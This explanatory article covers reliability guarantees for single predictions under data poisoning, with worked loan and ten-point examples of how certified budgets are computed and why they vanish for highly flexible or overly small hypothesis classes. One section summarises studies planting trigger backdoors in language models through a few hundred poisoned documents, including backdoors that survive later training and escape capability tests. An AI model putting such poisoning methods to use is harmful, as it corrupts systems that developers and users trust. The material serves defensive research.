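# Why reliability guarantees for single predictions can become vacuous for highly flexible hypothesis classes under data poisoning

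## What does a reliability guarantee for a single prediction promise?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, and a learning algorithm, or learner, produces the classifier from labeled training examples. A reliability guarantee for a single prediction is a statement that the label given to one input is correct, provided that certain assumptions hold. Such guarantees are hardest to give under data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training examples. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gave the first guarantee that a label is correct despite poisoning. It assumes that the true rule belongs to a set of candidate rules the designer fixes in advance, and that the attacker has corrupted no more than a stated share of the examples.

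*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2025) points out that this guarantee can become vacuous when the candidate set is very flexible. Suppose the set contains two classifiers that both fit the training data perfectly but give different labels to some new input. Either could be the true rule, so no learner can guarantee a label for that input, and the learner has to abstain. If the set can fit almost anything, this happens at almost every new input, so the learner almost never gives a guarantee, although any it does give is still true.

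### Average accuracy and the single case

The usual measure of a classifier is its population loss, the probability that it mislabels an input drawn at random from the source of the training data. A bank whose loan classifier has a population loss of 2% decides correctly for 98 applicants in 100, on average. But a refused applicant can't tell from this figure whether the refusal was a mistake.

Average accuracy also gives poor protection against someone who cares about only one decision. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) describes a loan applicant who changes part of a bank's training set so that the bank approves his application. If he succeeds, the bank's measured accuracy may barely change, because only one decision among thousands is different.

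Spam filters, which learn from mail that strangers send, are an older example. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. They also demonstrated "focused" attacks, which kept victims from receiving specific emails. The first attack damages overall accuracy, and most of the early theory of learning from corrupted data dealt with this kind of damage. The focused attack is an example of *instance-targeted poisoning*, in which the attacker knows a particular test point and corrupts the training data to cause an error on it. The learner isn't given this point, so it has to guard against an attack on every possible one.

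It is easy to find a motive for poisoning wherever users supply the data. Balcan and colleagues give the example of recommendation engines, where a company gains if the system favours its own product or marks down a competitor's. They also note that two groups of researchers showed in 2018 that targeted attacks can be powerful even when every added example is correctly labelled.

### What the attacker may do, and how little it can take

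A guarantee has to state what the attacker can do, and two models are common. Blum and Saless let the attacker *add* at most b examples to the training set without changing the rest. Balcan and colleagues and Hanneke and colleagues let the attacker *replace* up to a share η of the examples with arbitrary ones, so with 10,000 records and η = 1%, the attacker may rewrite 100 of them. The number b, or the share η, is the *corruption budget*. Replacement is harsher at equal numbers, since each false record also removes a true one, and the attacker chooses which. In both models, if the attacker stays within the budget, the true rule contradicts at most b (or a share η) of the examples the learner receives.

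For large language models, the best evidence suggests measuring a realistic poisoning budget in numbers of examples, not percentages. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text. The poison was meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In this case, the trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Producing gibberish after a trigger is a crude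 effect, quite different from flipping one chosen loan decision. But if the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays flat as the dataset grows, a fixed percentage is the wrong budget for a defence to use.

Adding clean data may not reduce the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) held a set of poisoned fine-tuning examples fixed and added clean examples of the same kind without the trigger, and in several experiments the backdoor grew stronger. They also found the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits trained on 500 poisoned images. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images, the rate at which the trigger caused the intended error on other digits rose from 9.8% to 60.5%. They propose that poisoned examples alone leave it unclear whether the trigger or the task itself accounts for the odd behaviour, and that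 clean examples of the same task indicate that it is the trigger. In their language-model experiments, the backdoor still required some minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data they added.

Two other results from 2026 bear on whether such attacks are practical. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that text planted in public comments on web pages could reach about 0.13% of crawled documents and survive the filtering that precedes training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors planted in the first stage of training survived clean later stages, and that attacks succeeded more often on larger models. Tests of the models' abilities on clean inputs did not reveal the backdoors. None of these experiments tested a learner with a guarantee,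 so they are evidence about the threat and not about the defence, but they do give reason to assume a nonzero poisoning budget.

### The terms, on a four-line loan file

Suppose a bank judges applicants only by income. It has four past cases with their correct decisions: refuse at 20,000 and 30,000, and approve at 45,000 and 60,000.

The *target function* is the unknown rule that gives every input its correct label. Suppose it is "approve from 40,000 upward". The *hypothesis class* is the set of classifiers the learner treats as possible true rules, for instance every rule of the form "approve from t upward". *Realizability* is the assumption that the target function belongs to the hypothesis class. It holds for this bank but would fail if the correct decision also depended on the applicant's debts. The *training error* of a classifier is the share of training examples whose recorded label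 differs from the one it gives. A cutoff at 50,000 wrongly refuses the applicant with 45,000, so its training error is one in four.

The *VC dimension* measures how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Income cutoffs have VC dimension 1, because a cutoff can put any single applicant on either side, but no cutoff approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. If the bank plotted income against debt and separated approvals from refusals with a straight line, the VC dimension would be 3.

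Finally, to *abstain* is to give no guaranteed label for an input. An applicant with 38,000 is a natural case for abstaining, because every cutoff above 30,000 and up to 45,000 fits the file, and some of these cutoffs approve the applicant while others refuse.

### Right, or "I don't know"

Long before anyone certified predictions against poisoning, Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, asked for a learner that never misclassifies anything. Probably approximately correct learning, the standard at the time, allowed the learned rule to err on a small share of inputs. Rivest and Sloan wanted the rule to abstain instead. Their learner produces a program that answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know", and they called the learner *reliable* if the program answers "Yes" only for positive examples and "No" only for negative ones. In one of their illustrations,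 which uses the American tax definition of a dependent, the program may answer "I don't know" for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening generations have all died, but it must not classify her wrongly.

They noticed that a learner can be perfectly reliable under this definition by looking at no examples and always outputting "I don't know". So they also required usefulness, which means that, with high probability, the program abstains on no more than a small fraction of inputs, where the user chooses the fraction.

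Their method keeps a list of every candidate formula that is consistent with all the examples so far. Given a new input, the learner evaluates every formula on the list. It outputs their answer if they all agree and "I don't know" if they don't. This is reliable because the true formula is on the list, so a unanimous answer is also the true formula's answer. Most of the work in the paper is keeping the list short enough to handle. A teacher breaks a complicated concept into simple subconcepts and teaches one per lesson, so that each lesson has a manageable number of candidates. In later lessons, the learner discards any example on which the remaining formulas for an earlier subconcept disagree.

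El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied how often a classifier this cautious must abstain. They described a classifier that may abstain by its *coverage* (the probability that it gives a label) and its *risk* (its error rate when it does). They call zero risk with certainty *perfect learning*. Their strategy again requires unanimity. It labels an input only if the input lies in the *agreement region*, where all the classifiers that fit the training data predict the same label. They proved that no other strategy that guarantees zero risk has larger coverage. If a learner labels a point on which two fitting classifiers disagree, at least one of them predicts a different label from the learner's, and the data don't rule out that classifier as the target function.

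For a finite class they could also bound the coverage from below. With m clean random examples and N classifiers in the class, the coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If the number of possible inputs is smaller than N, it replaces N in the bound. With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the bound guarantees coverage of at least 99.3% for a class of 100 rules, but only about 31% for a class of 10,000. At 15,000 rules the bound is below zero and therefore vacuous. This is a worst-case bound, and many classes do far better, but El-Yaniv and Wiener gave examples of classes and data for which the loss of coverage is of this order.

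Infinite classes can have zero coverage even when their VC dimension is small. One example uses straight lines in the plane, with data spread evenly over two arcs that bulge towards each other and a true boundary that runs between them. However many examples the learner collects, the region where all lines that fit the data agree touches each arc only at the training points. A new point therefore falls outside this region with probability one, so the coverage is zero even though no attacker is involved and every label is correct. Coverage depends on the data distribution as well as the class, since the same lines do get a nontrivial coverage guarantee if the inputs come from a finite mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions.

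### The promise when some of the data may be false

The proof requires that the true rule be among the candidates at the start and that no example eliminate it. A poisoner attacks the second requirement. Suppose the poisoner adds one false record, "approve at 34,000", to the loan file. The cutoffs that fit all five records now lie above 30,000 and no higher than 34,000, so they all approve an applicant with 35,000. Before the attack, the learner would have abstained on this applicant. Now it approves, which is wrong because the true cutoff is 40,000.

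Balcan and colleagues repaired the argument by letting candidates contradict as many examples as the corruption budget allows. Their learner outputs a label and a robustness level b, with the guarantee that *the label is correct if the target function belongs to the hypothesis class and at most b training examples are corrupted.* A bank that receives "approve, b = 3" can conclude that approval is the correct decision if the correct rule is an income cutoff and no more than three records in the file are false.

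Within those two conditions the promise is unusually strong. It holds even against an attacker who knows the applicant in advance and uses the whole budget on that one case. In its basic form it involves no probability. Blum and Saless note that their basic definitions do not need the training examples to be a random sample; random sampling matters only for working out how many inputs will receive a guarantee. The promise is also that the prediction is correct, whereas most earlier theoretical defences certified only that a bounded attack could not have changed it. That kind of stability does not ensure correctness, since a spam filter that passes every message is perfectly stable but wrong about all spam.

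The user is responsible for the two conditions, which data cannot confirm. A file with a few well-chosen false records may look exactly like a clean file produced by a different rule. Data can sometimes show that the conditions do not both hold. If every classifier in the class contradicts more than b of the examples, then either the class is wrong or the budget is too small.

The trivial solution of 1988 is still available. A learner that abstains on every input always keeps the promise, so we should measure how many inputs get a label with a useful budget. A bounded attack cannot produce a wrong label whose guarantee covers that attack, but Balcan and colleagues point out that it may well make the learner abstain on a chosen input. The applicant who tampers with the bank's file can't obtain a certified approval he doesn't deserve, but he may still be able to block a rival's deserved one.

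## How does the best possible learner compute its guarantee?

Balcan and colleagues found the largest corruption budget that any reliable learner can certify for a given input. Their algorithm works for any hypothesis class and reaches this limit at every input. For each new input, it has to rerun a routine that finds the classifier with the fewest mistakes on a set of labelled examples.

### What the learner must output

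The learner receives a training set S′ of m examples, some of them possibly false. For every input x it then gives a label y and a robustness level η. Under the 2022 definition, the learner is robustly reliable if every such output meets this condition:

> If S′ differs from some set S in at most a share η of its examples, and some rule f in the hypothesis class labels all of S correctly, then y = f(x).

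Poisoning could have turned many different clean sets into the same S′, and the learner can't determine which one it started from, so the condition covers all of them. When the learner abstains, it outputs a negative η, which guarantees nothing because no two sets can differ in a negative share of their examples.

Counts are easier to work with than shares, so let b = ηm. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) states the guarantee as the condition that every classifier in the class that gives x a different label makes more than b mistakes on the training set. This condition also indicates how to compute b.

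### Counting the mistakes that each label needs

In one example, ten training points lie on a line at the integers from 1 to 10. Points 1 to 6 are positive, and points 7 to 10 are negative. The hypothesis class contains every classifier that changes sign at most once, in either direction. The new input is 2.5.

The learner first finds the fewest mistakes that a classifier can make on the ten points while labelling 2.5 positive. The minimum is zero, because a classifier that switches from positive to negative at 6.5 fits all ten.

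The learner then does the same for a negative label. A classifier that starts out positive must switch before 2.5, so it gets points 3, 4, 5 and 6 wrong, which is 4 mistakes. A classifier that starts out negative and turns positive just after 2.5 gets points 1, 2 and 7 to 10 wrong, which is 6 mistakes. The all-negative classifier also makes 6. Any classifier that labels 2.5 negative therefore makes at least 4 mistakes. The learner predicts "positive" and certifies a budget of 3, one less than that minimum.

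In general, let k(y) be the fewest mistakes on the training set by any classifier in the class that gives x the label y. The learner predicts the label with the smaller k and certifies

b = max{k(positive), k(negative)} − 1.

If the two numbers are equal, it abstains. Balcan and colleagues write the same rule in shares, where "one mistake fewer" becomes "minus 1/m". Here are the results for several inputs in the ten-point example:

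| Input | Mistakes needed for "positive" | Mistakes needed for "negative" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | positive, b = 3 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 5 | positive, b = 4 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 4 | positive, b = 3 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 2 | positive, b = 1 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 1 | positive, b = 0 |
| 6.5 | 0 | 0 | abstain |
| 8.5 | 2 | 0 | negative, b = 1 |

The budget mostly shrinks as the input approaches the gap between 6 and 7, where the labels change. At 5.5 it is zero, so the label is certain only if every example is uncorrupted. The budget is also smaller at 0.5 than at 1.5, because 0.5 lies outside the data and a classifier can be negative there and positive on all ten points with only 4 mistakes. If the class allowed any number of sign changes, a classifier with no mistakes could give either label to any new input, so the learner would always abstain on new inputs.

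The rule also works when no classifier fits the whole training set. Suppose point 3 carries a negative label. The best classifier that labels 2.5 positive now makes 1 mistake, and the best one that labels it negative makes 3, so the learner certifies "positive" with b = 2. This guarantee is informative only for attacks on one or two examples, because at least one example must have been attacked. If point 4 is negative too, the best classifier for either label makes 2 mistakes, so the learner abstains. The true classifier could give either label if the attack budget is 2 or more, and no classifier is consistent with a smaller budget.

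### Copies of the test point

A routine that minimizes training error has no option to force a negative label on the test point 2.5. Balcan and colleagues force a label by adding m + 1 copies of the test point with that label to the training data, then running the routine as usual.

In the example, the learner adds eleven copies of 2.5 labeled negative. A classifier that labels 2.5 positive now makes at least 11 mistakes, while any classifier that labels it negative makes at most 10, one for each original point. The routine must therefore return a classifier that labels 2.5 negative. The copies add no mistakes for such a classifier, so the routine picks the one with the fewest mistakes on the original data, which makes 4.

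Checking a single budget takes fewer copies. Blum and colleagues add the test point with the opposite label and a weight of b + 1. The certificate for budget b holds exactly when every classifier has a total error above b. For b = 3, the learner adds four negative copies of 2.5, and the lowest total error is 4, so the certificate holds. For b = 4, it adds five copies, and a classifier that switches at 2.4 has a total error of 4, so the certificate fails.

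### Why the certified label is correct

Suppose the learner outputs "positive" with budget b, the target function belongs to the class, and at most b training examples are false. The target function then contradicts at most b of the examples, while every classifier in the class that labels x negative contradicts at least b + 1. The target function must therefore label x positive.

The argument needs realizability because the learner counts mistakes only for classifiers in its class. Balcan and colleagues also treat the case where no classifier in the class is perfect even on clean data. A certified label can then be wrong only if every classifier in the class with low error on the clean data also mislabels that input.

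A user may not need the whole training set to check a certificate. Blum and colleagues study the smallest subset of the examples that is enough to prove the label. If all ten points in the example are true, points 2 and 3 are enough, since a classifier that is positive at both and changes sign at most once must be positive at 2.5. Proving the label for b = 3 takes eight points, such as 3 to 10. The subset must include points 3 to 6, because they are the only four mistakes of a classifier that switches from positive to negative at 2.4. It must also include four of the other six points, so that a classifier that switches from negative to positive at 2.6 makes four mistakes too.

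### Why no learner can certify more

No learner can certify a budget of 4 at 2.5. Suppose the target function switches from positive to negative at 2.4. Points 3 to 6 would then be negative in the clean data, and an attacker who relabelled those four points would produce exactly the training set in the example. The guarantee "positive, b = 4" would be false, because the target function labels 2.5 negative. A learner can't certify "negative" either, since a classifier that labels 2.5 positive fits all ten points.

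The same argument works for any class. If some classifier labels x differently and makes b mistakes on the training set, the learner can't rule out that this classifier is the true rule and those b examples are false. Blum and Saless call the algorithm pointwise optimal for this reason.

This determines which budget the learner can certify for the training set it has received. A designer also wants to know, before any attack, which inputs will keep their certificates. Balcan and colleagues define the η-robustly-reliable region as the set of inputs on which the learner does not abstain and certifies its prediction at a level of at least η, however an attacker with budget η alters the clean data.

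In the example, suppose that all ten points are true and the target function switches at 6.5. An attacker who may replace two examples relabels points 3 and 4 as negative. As shown above, the learner then abstains at 2.5. The attack changed only two examples but removed the input's certificate for three false examples. This is consistent with the certificate, which concerned the label, because the learner gave no wrong label. But 2.5 is in the reliable region only for a budget of 1.

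No other reliable learner could certify a label for 2.5 at this budget either. The classifiers that switch at 6.5 and at 2.4 differ on points 3, 4, 5 and 6. Relabelling points 3 and 4 produces a training set halfway between them. An attacker could have reached it by changing two labels in clean data that follow either classifier. The learner sees the same ten examples in both cases, but the correct label for 2.5 is positive in one and negative in the other. Whichever label it certified with a budget of 2 would be wrong in one of the cases.

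### Why the radius is 2η

The general proof has the same structure. Suppose some classifier g in the class differs from the target function f on at most 2b of the clean examples and gives x a different label. The attacker relabels half of the examples on which f and g differ so that they follow g. The result is at most b changes away from both a dataset that f labels perfectly and one that g labels perfectly. (If the number of differences is odd, the larger half is still no more than b.) No reliable learner can then certify x with budget b.

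Conversely, if every classifier that differs from the target function on at most 2b clean training examples agrees with it on x, the learner keeps its certificate after an attack on b examples. The learner considers all classifiers with at most b mistakes on the training set it received. Such a classifier may disagree with the target function on the b examples that the attacker changed and on b others, so it differs from the target function on at most 2b clean examples. By assumption, all of these classifiers agree on x, so the learner certifies their common label.

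The η-robustly-reliable region is therefore exactly the agreement region of all classifiers that differ from the target function on at most a share 2η of the clean examples. One η covers the attacker's changes, and the other covers the mistakes the learner must tolerate because it can't identify the false examples.

The factor of 2 depends on the attacker being able to replace examples. Blum and Saless consider an attacker who can only add examples, and point out that this attacker's best strategy is to add nothing. Added examples can only increase a classifier's number of mistakes, so a classifier that already had too many stays ruled out. The radius is then b instead of 2b. In the ten-point example, the input 2.5 is certified for budget 3 against an attacker who adds examples, but only for budget 1 against one who replaces them.

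When the training data are drawn at random, the result carries over from the sample to the population. If the sample has on the order of (v + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, where v is the VC dimension of the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier's rate of disagreement with the target function on the sample is within ε of its rate on the population. The reliable region then contains the population agreement region of radius 2η + ε and lies inside the one of radius 2η − ε. Balcan and colleagues show that allowing the guarantee to fail with probability γ over the draw of the data raises the upper limit on the learner's expected coverage by only 2γ, apart from sampling error.

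The person running the system can't see any of these regions directly, because they have neither the clean data nor the target function, but they can test a point x using only the received data. If all classifiers with a training error of at most 3η on that data agree on x, then x is in the η-robustly-reliable region. This works because a classifier within 2η of the target function on the clean data can gain at most another η in error when the attacker changes the examples, so the test includes every such classifier.

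Because the operator can't see the clean data, the test leaves out some inputs that may belong to the region. With a budget of 1, it accepts the input 2.5, where a negative label means making 4 mistakes, but not 3.5, where a negative label means making 3. If all ten points are true, 3.5 belongs to the region, but the operator can't rule out that one of the points 4, 5 and 6 is false. Balcan and colleagues suggest using such estimates in federated learning, where many separate machines hold the training data. If an attacker might control machines with a share η of the data, the operator can estimate how often the system would abstain, and collect more data or secure the machines better if it would abstain too often.

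### What the computation costs

The algorithm needs the lowest error for each label. One ordinary training run gives the lower of the two errors and the predicted label. Finding the other error requires a new run for every test point, with copies of that point added to the training data. Blum and Saless consider this generally impractical even when each run is efficient, but they found faster methods for some special cases.

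Even a single run is often slow, because the routine must find the classifier with the fewest mistakes. Most practical training instead minimizes a smoother substitute such as logistic loss. *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Munteanu, Omlor and Phillips, 2026) studies this problem for linear classifiers, which separate the classes with a line, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The best known algorithms take on the order of n^d steps for n examples with d features, so 1,000 examples take about a million steps with two features but 10^30 with ten. The paper proves that no algorithm can do substantially better if it only tests which side of a boundary each point lies on, as nearly all known methods do. Under a standard conjecture in computational geometry, the same limit applies to other algorithms too.

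*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the robustness of a test point as the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some classifier in the class fits all the data and gives the point the attacker's label. This is the number k for that label, so the certified budget is k − 1. The paper proves that deciding whether k is below a given threshold is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. So no known algorithm is fast on every instance, and finding one would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems believed to be hard.

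The proof turns a known hard problem, vertex cover, into a poisoning problem. A vertex cover of a network is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every link. The dataset has one feature for each node and one extra feature. Each node becomes a negative example with a 1 in its own feature and zeros elsewhere. Each link becomes a positive example with a 1 in the features of its two ends and in the extra feature. The test point has a 1 in the extra feature only, and the attacker wants it to be classified as negative.

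A linear classifier adds up the weights of the features that equal 1 and outputs "negative" if the sum is below zero. For the test point to be negative, the extra feature must have a negative weight. A link's example can then be positive only if at least one of its ends has a positive weight, which makes that node's own example positive, against its label. So for every link, the attacker must relabel either the example of at least one end or the link's own example. Relabelling the link's example never reduces the number of changes, because relabelling one end instead would also work. The smallest successful attack is therefore as large as the smallest vertex cover, which is two nodes for a triangle.

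The published proof sketch does not account for the constant that a linear classifier may add to its sum. With every weight at 0.9 and a constant of −1, the classifier labels the test point negative and fits all the labels without changing any of them. This gap is easy to close by adding enough copies of a positive example with zeros in every feature, because a classifier with a negative constant would then misclassify too many examples. The theorem doesn't conflict with the n^d algorithms, because the number of features in this construction grows with the network.

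The problem is hard mainly for the defender. An attacker can show that an attack with b changes exists by exhibiting one classifier and counting its mistakes, but to certify a budget of b, the defender must prove that no such classifier exists.

An approximate answer can also make the guarantee false. Suppose an optimizer that must label 2.5 negative in the ten-point example stops early and returns the all-negative classifier, which makes 6 mistakes. The learner would then certify a budget of 5, although 4 false examples are enough to make the label wrong. A safe approximation has to underestimate the number of mistakes that the other label needs.

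Gupta and colleagues compute such an underestimate by splitting the training data into blocks, solving the problem exactly within each block, and adding up the results. No single classifier can make fewer mistakes on a block than that block's minimum, so the sum never exceeds the true number. The sum can be smaller, because each block can use a different classifier. If we split the ten points into 1 to 5 and 6 to 10, a negative label at 2.5 forces 2 mistakes in the first block and 1 in the second. The sum is 3, so the learner can certify a budget of 2 instead of 3.

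They also computed an overestimate, by adding m + 1 copies of the test point and training in the ordinary way. The overestimate and underestimate were usually far apart on the 15 datasets. For an income-prediction task with 80,136 training examples, the average overestimate was 2,542 label changes and the average underestimate was 87. The underestimate was above zero for about 15% of that task's test points and above 500 for 5%. On four of the datasets, the average underestimate was 0.00. Computing each underestimate took up to four minutes on average, depending on the dataset.

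The overestimates also limit what any learner could certify with this class. In a task of telling handwritten 4s from 0s, with 1,404 training images, the average overestimate was about 11 label changes. For one image of a 0, changing two labels was enough for a linear classifier to fit the data and classify the image as a 4, so even the optimal algorithm could certify that image only for a budget of 1. An actual attack may well need more changes, because the certificate has to allow for every classifier in the class that fits well enough, including those that ordinary training would be unlikely to find. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels they had identified and retrained, the new classifier gave the attacker's label only about 17% of the time on the digits, though almost always on one set of tweets.

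## Why does the guarantee disappear when the class can fit almost anything?

The budget of 3 at the input 2.5 depended on the restriction that no classifier in the class could change sign more than once. A more flexible class can lose its certificates altogether, because two classifiers may fit the training data perfectly and still disagree on an input x. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners* (Blum and Saless, 2026), the published version of their 2025 paper, gives this reason first.

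### Two classifiers that both fit the data

Suppose two classifiers in the class, h₀ and h₁, fit every training example but disagree on x. If a learner outputs a label for x with a budget of zero or more, one of these classifiers gives x the opposite label. That classifier could be the target function even if no training example is false, and the guarantee would then be wrong. The learner can avoid this only by abstaining. The optimal algorithm abstains because each label for x is given by a classifier that makes no mistakes on the training data.

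The learner must abstain even when there is no attacker and the user knows that every training label is correct. A positive budget only enlarges the set of classifiers that must agree on x, and h₀ and h₁ always belong to that set. So if the learner can't certify an input for this reason at budget zero, it can't certify that input at any budget.

The learner can't recover the guarantee by using the fact that its examples are a random sample. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed this in their optimality proof with a distribution that gives x a small probability, say 1%, and divides the other 99% equally among the m points of the training set. This distribution can produce the same training set again, and the learner would then label x as before. If the target function is whichever of h₀ and h₁ contradicts that label, the learner is wrong on 1% of inputs. With ten training points, the chance that ten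 draws produce exactly those ten is only about 1 in 3,000, but a guarantee of certainty has to cover that case too.

The learner can't prefer the more natural explanation either. Suppose h₀ changes sign once, at 6.5, while h₁ does the same but also turns negative between 2.4 and 2.6. Most people would find h₁ contrived, but both classifiers belong to the class, and the definition gives the learner no other basis for choosing between them. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learning*, a short summary of Blum and Saless's work, notes that the learner must abstain even when one explanation is much simpler than the other. Blum and Saless address this by making the guarantee depend on how simple the target function is.

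### The class of all functions

The most flexible class contains every function from inputs to labels. Its advantage is that realizability always holds as long as each input has a single correct label, so the user doesn't have to guess what kind of rule the target function is.

With such a flexible class, the learner must abstain on every input x that is missing from the training set. If we reverse any function's label at x alone, the new function is also in the class and makes exactly as many mistakes on the training set, because x isn't there. Both labels for x therefore fit the training set equally well. A vote among the fitting functions wouldn't help. If the number of possible inputs is finite, we can pair each fitting function with the one that differs from it only at x, so exactly half of them label x positive.

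Inputs that appear in the training set are the only exception. Suppose x appears k times, always with the same label, and no other input in the set has contradictory labels. A function that gives x the opposite label must make k mistakes, so the learner certifies a budget of k − 1. If a bank's file contains three applicants with an income of 45,000, all approved, the learner can certify "approve" for a fourth applicant with that income with a budget of 2. The budget is 0 for an income that appears only once, and the learner abstains on an income that isn't in the file, even one as close as 45,001.

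The guarantee is now a count of exact repeats, and under attack it works like a majority vote. Suppose five correct records with the same income are labeled "approve". If the learner receives them unaltered, it certifies "approve" with a budget of 4. If an attacker relabels two, "approve" still wins three to two, and the learner certifies it with a budget of 2. If the attacker relabels three, the learner certifies "refuse" with a budget of 2. The applicant gets the wrong answer, but this doesn't violate the guarantee because the three false records exceed the budget.

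Repeats are rare when inputs have many features. Thirty yes-or-no questions allow about 1.07 billion sets of answers. If all are equally likely, a bank with a million past applicants will find an exact match for fewer than one new applicant in 1,000. With continuous measurements, the chance of an exact match is zero, and so is the coverage, however much data the bank collects.

A learner that may occasionally issue false certificates does little better. Suppose that inputs never repeat and that the learner may issue false certificates on at most 5% of training sets. Consider two target functions that differ only at x. They produce the same training sets, because x never appears in them. The learner may certify "positive" at x on at most 5% of those sets, because that certificate is false under one function, and "negative" on at most 5%, because that is false under the other. It can therefore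 certify x on at most 10% of the sets. This 10% is the 2γ in the coverage limit of Balcan and colleagues, with γ = 5%.

### Adding sign changes one at a time

A class can lose all its certificates without containing every function. In the ten-point example, points 1 to 6 are positive and points 7 to 10 are negative. The table shows what the optimal learner outputs as the class allows more sign changes.

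| Sign changes allowed | Mistakes needed for "positive" at 2.5 | Mistakes needed for "negative" at 2.5 | Output at 2.5 | Output at 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | positive, b = 5 | positive, b = 5 |
| at most 1 | 0 | 4 | positive, b = 3 | negative, b = 1 |
| at most 2 | 0 | 2 | positive, b = 1 | negative, b = 1 |
| at most 3 | 0 | 0 | abstain | abstain |

With two changes, a classifier can start negative, turn positive just after 2.5 and turn negative again at 6.5. It gets only points 1 and 2 wrong, so the budget at 2.5 falls from 3 to 1. With a third change, it can make no mistakes by starting positive, turning negative at 2.4, returning to positive at 2.6 and turning negative again at 6.5.

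The same argument applies in every gap between the ten points and beyond either end. With three changes allowed, the learner abstains on every input outside the training set and certifies each of the ten training points for a budget of 0. It would give the same outputs for the class of all functions, so making the class more flexible does not weaken the guarantee further.

Three sign changes require little flexibility. As Blum and Saless note, a polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so classifying by the sign of a cubic is enough to cause the collapse. Fitting every possible labelling of ten points would take nine changes, but the class only has to fit the data's actual labels plus one arbitrary label at the new input. If the simplest classifier that fits the data has c sign changes, c + 2 are always enough, because the classifier can switch to the other label just before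 the new input and switch back just after it.

More data of the same kind doesn't fix this. Suppose the learner has 600 positive points followed by 400 negative ones, and the new input lies in the middle of the positive points. If a classifier can change labels at most twice, it must make at least 300 mistakes to label this input negative, so the learner certifies a budget of 299. If it can change labels three times, it can label the input negative without making any mistakes.

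When a learner certifies an input, enlarging the class can lower the budget but can't raise it. The larger class contains all the old classifiers, so the fewest mistakes needed for each label can only stay the same or fall. The smallest class available therefore gives the largest budgets, but the first row of the table shows why a designer shouldn't choose it for that reason alone.

### When the class is too small

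With no sign changes allowed, the class contains only two classifiers: all-positive, which makes 4 mistakes, and all-negative, which makes 6. The learner therefore predicts "positive" with a budget of 5 at every input, including 8.5.

Suppose that all ten labels are true and that the target function turns negative at 6.5. The certified label at 8.5 is then wrong, although nobody has attacked the data and the stated budget is the largest in the table. The learner counted mistakes correctly, but it compared only the two constant classifiers, and the target function is neither. Its guarantee is still true as a conditional statement that the label is positive if the correct rule is constant and at most 5 examples are false. Because the first condition is false, the guarantee gives the user no information about the label at 8.5.

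A guarantee can therefore be vacuous in two ways. If the class is too large, the guarantee is true but the learner almost never gives it, like Rivest and Sloan's program that answers "I don't know" to everything. If the class is too small, the learner gives the guarantee readily, but it rests on a false assumption. In the extreme case, the class contains only the all-negative function, so no classifier supports the other label and the learner can certify every input as negative for any poisoning budget. Balcan and colleagues remark that a learner that always certifies "negative" is robustly reliable only if the class is this small.

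The second failure is more dangerous because it's harder to notice. An operator can count abstentions, but a wrong certificate looks the same as a right one and may have a larger budget. In the constant example, the data do give some warning, because even the better classifier contradicts four of the ten records. An operator who is sure that at most three records are false can reject the class, but one who allows for four or five can't.

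Often the data don't reveal that a class is too small to contain the target function. Suppose the target is negative between 2.4 and 2.6, as well as above 6.5. All ten labels are the same as before, so the class with one sign change still fits them perfectly, and its learner wrongly certifies "positive, b = 3" at 2.5. The learner that allows three changes abstains there, which seemed too cautious before but is now correct. The user can't tell from the ten points whether the target has one sign change or three.

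One response is to weaken the guarantee, as Balcan and colleagues do when no classifier in the class is perfect. The user sets a tolerance ν, the share of the clean examples that an acceptable classifier may get wrong, and the learner can certify a label only if every acceptable classifier in the class predicts it. With only constant classifiers and ν = 40%, the learner still outputs "positive" at 8.5, now with a budget of 1. This correctly describes what the best constant classifier predicts, but it doesn't help someone who wants the correct label.

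Tolerating ordinary errors also lowers the budget the learner can certify, because all classifiers with a training error of at most η + ν must now agree, instead of only those with at most η. In the class with one sign change, allowing for two ordinary errors among the ten points lowers the certified budget at 2.5 from 3 to 1, and allowing for four makes the learner abstain. Relaxing the assumption in this way, like enlarging the class, makes the second kind of vacuity less likely and the first kind more likely.

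### Altered inputs and unfamiliar data

The dependence on agreement also arises without poisoning. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies learners trained on clean data but tested on problematic inputs. In the first setting, an attacker alters the test input, as a loan applicant might by misstating an income. The learner sees only the altered input. It outputs a label and a reliability radius, which is a distance rather than a number of false examples. The label is correct if the attacker has moved the input by less than this distance and the target function belongs to the class.

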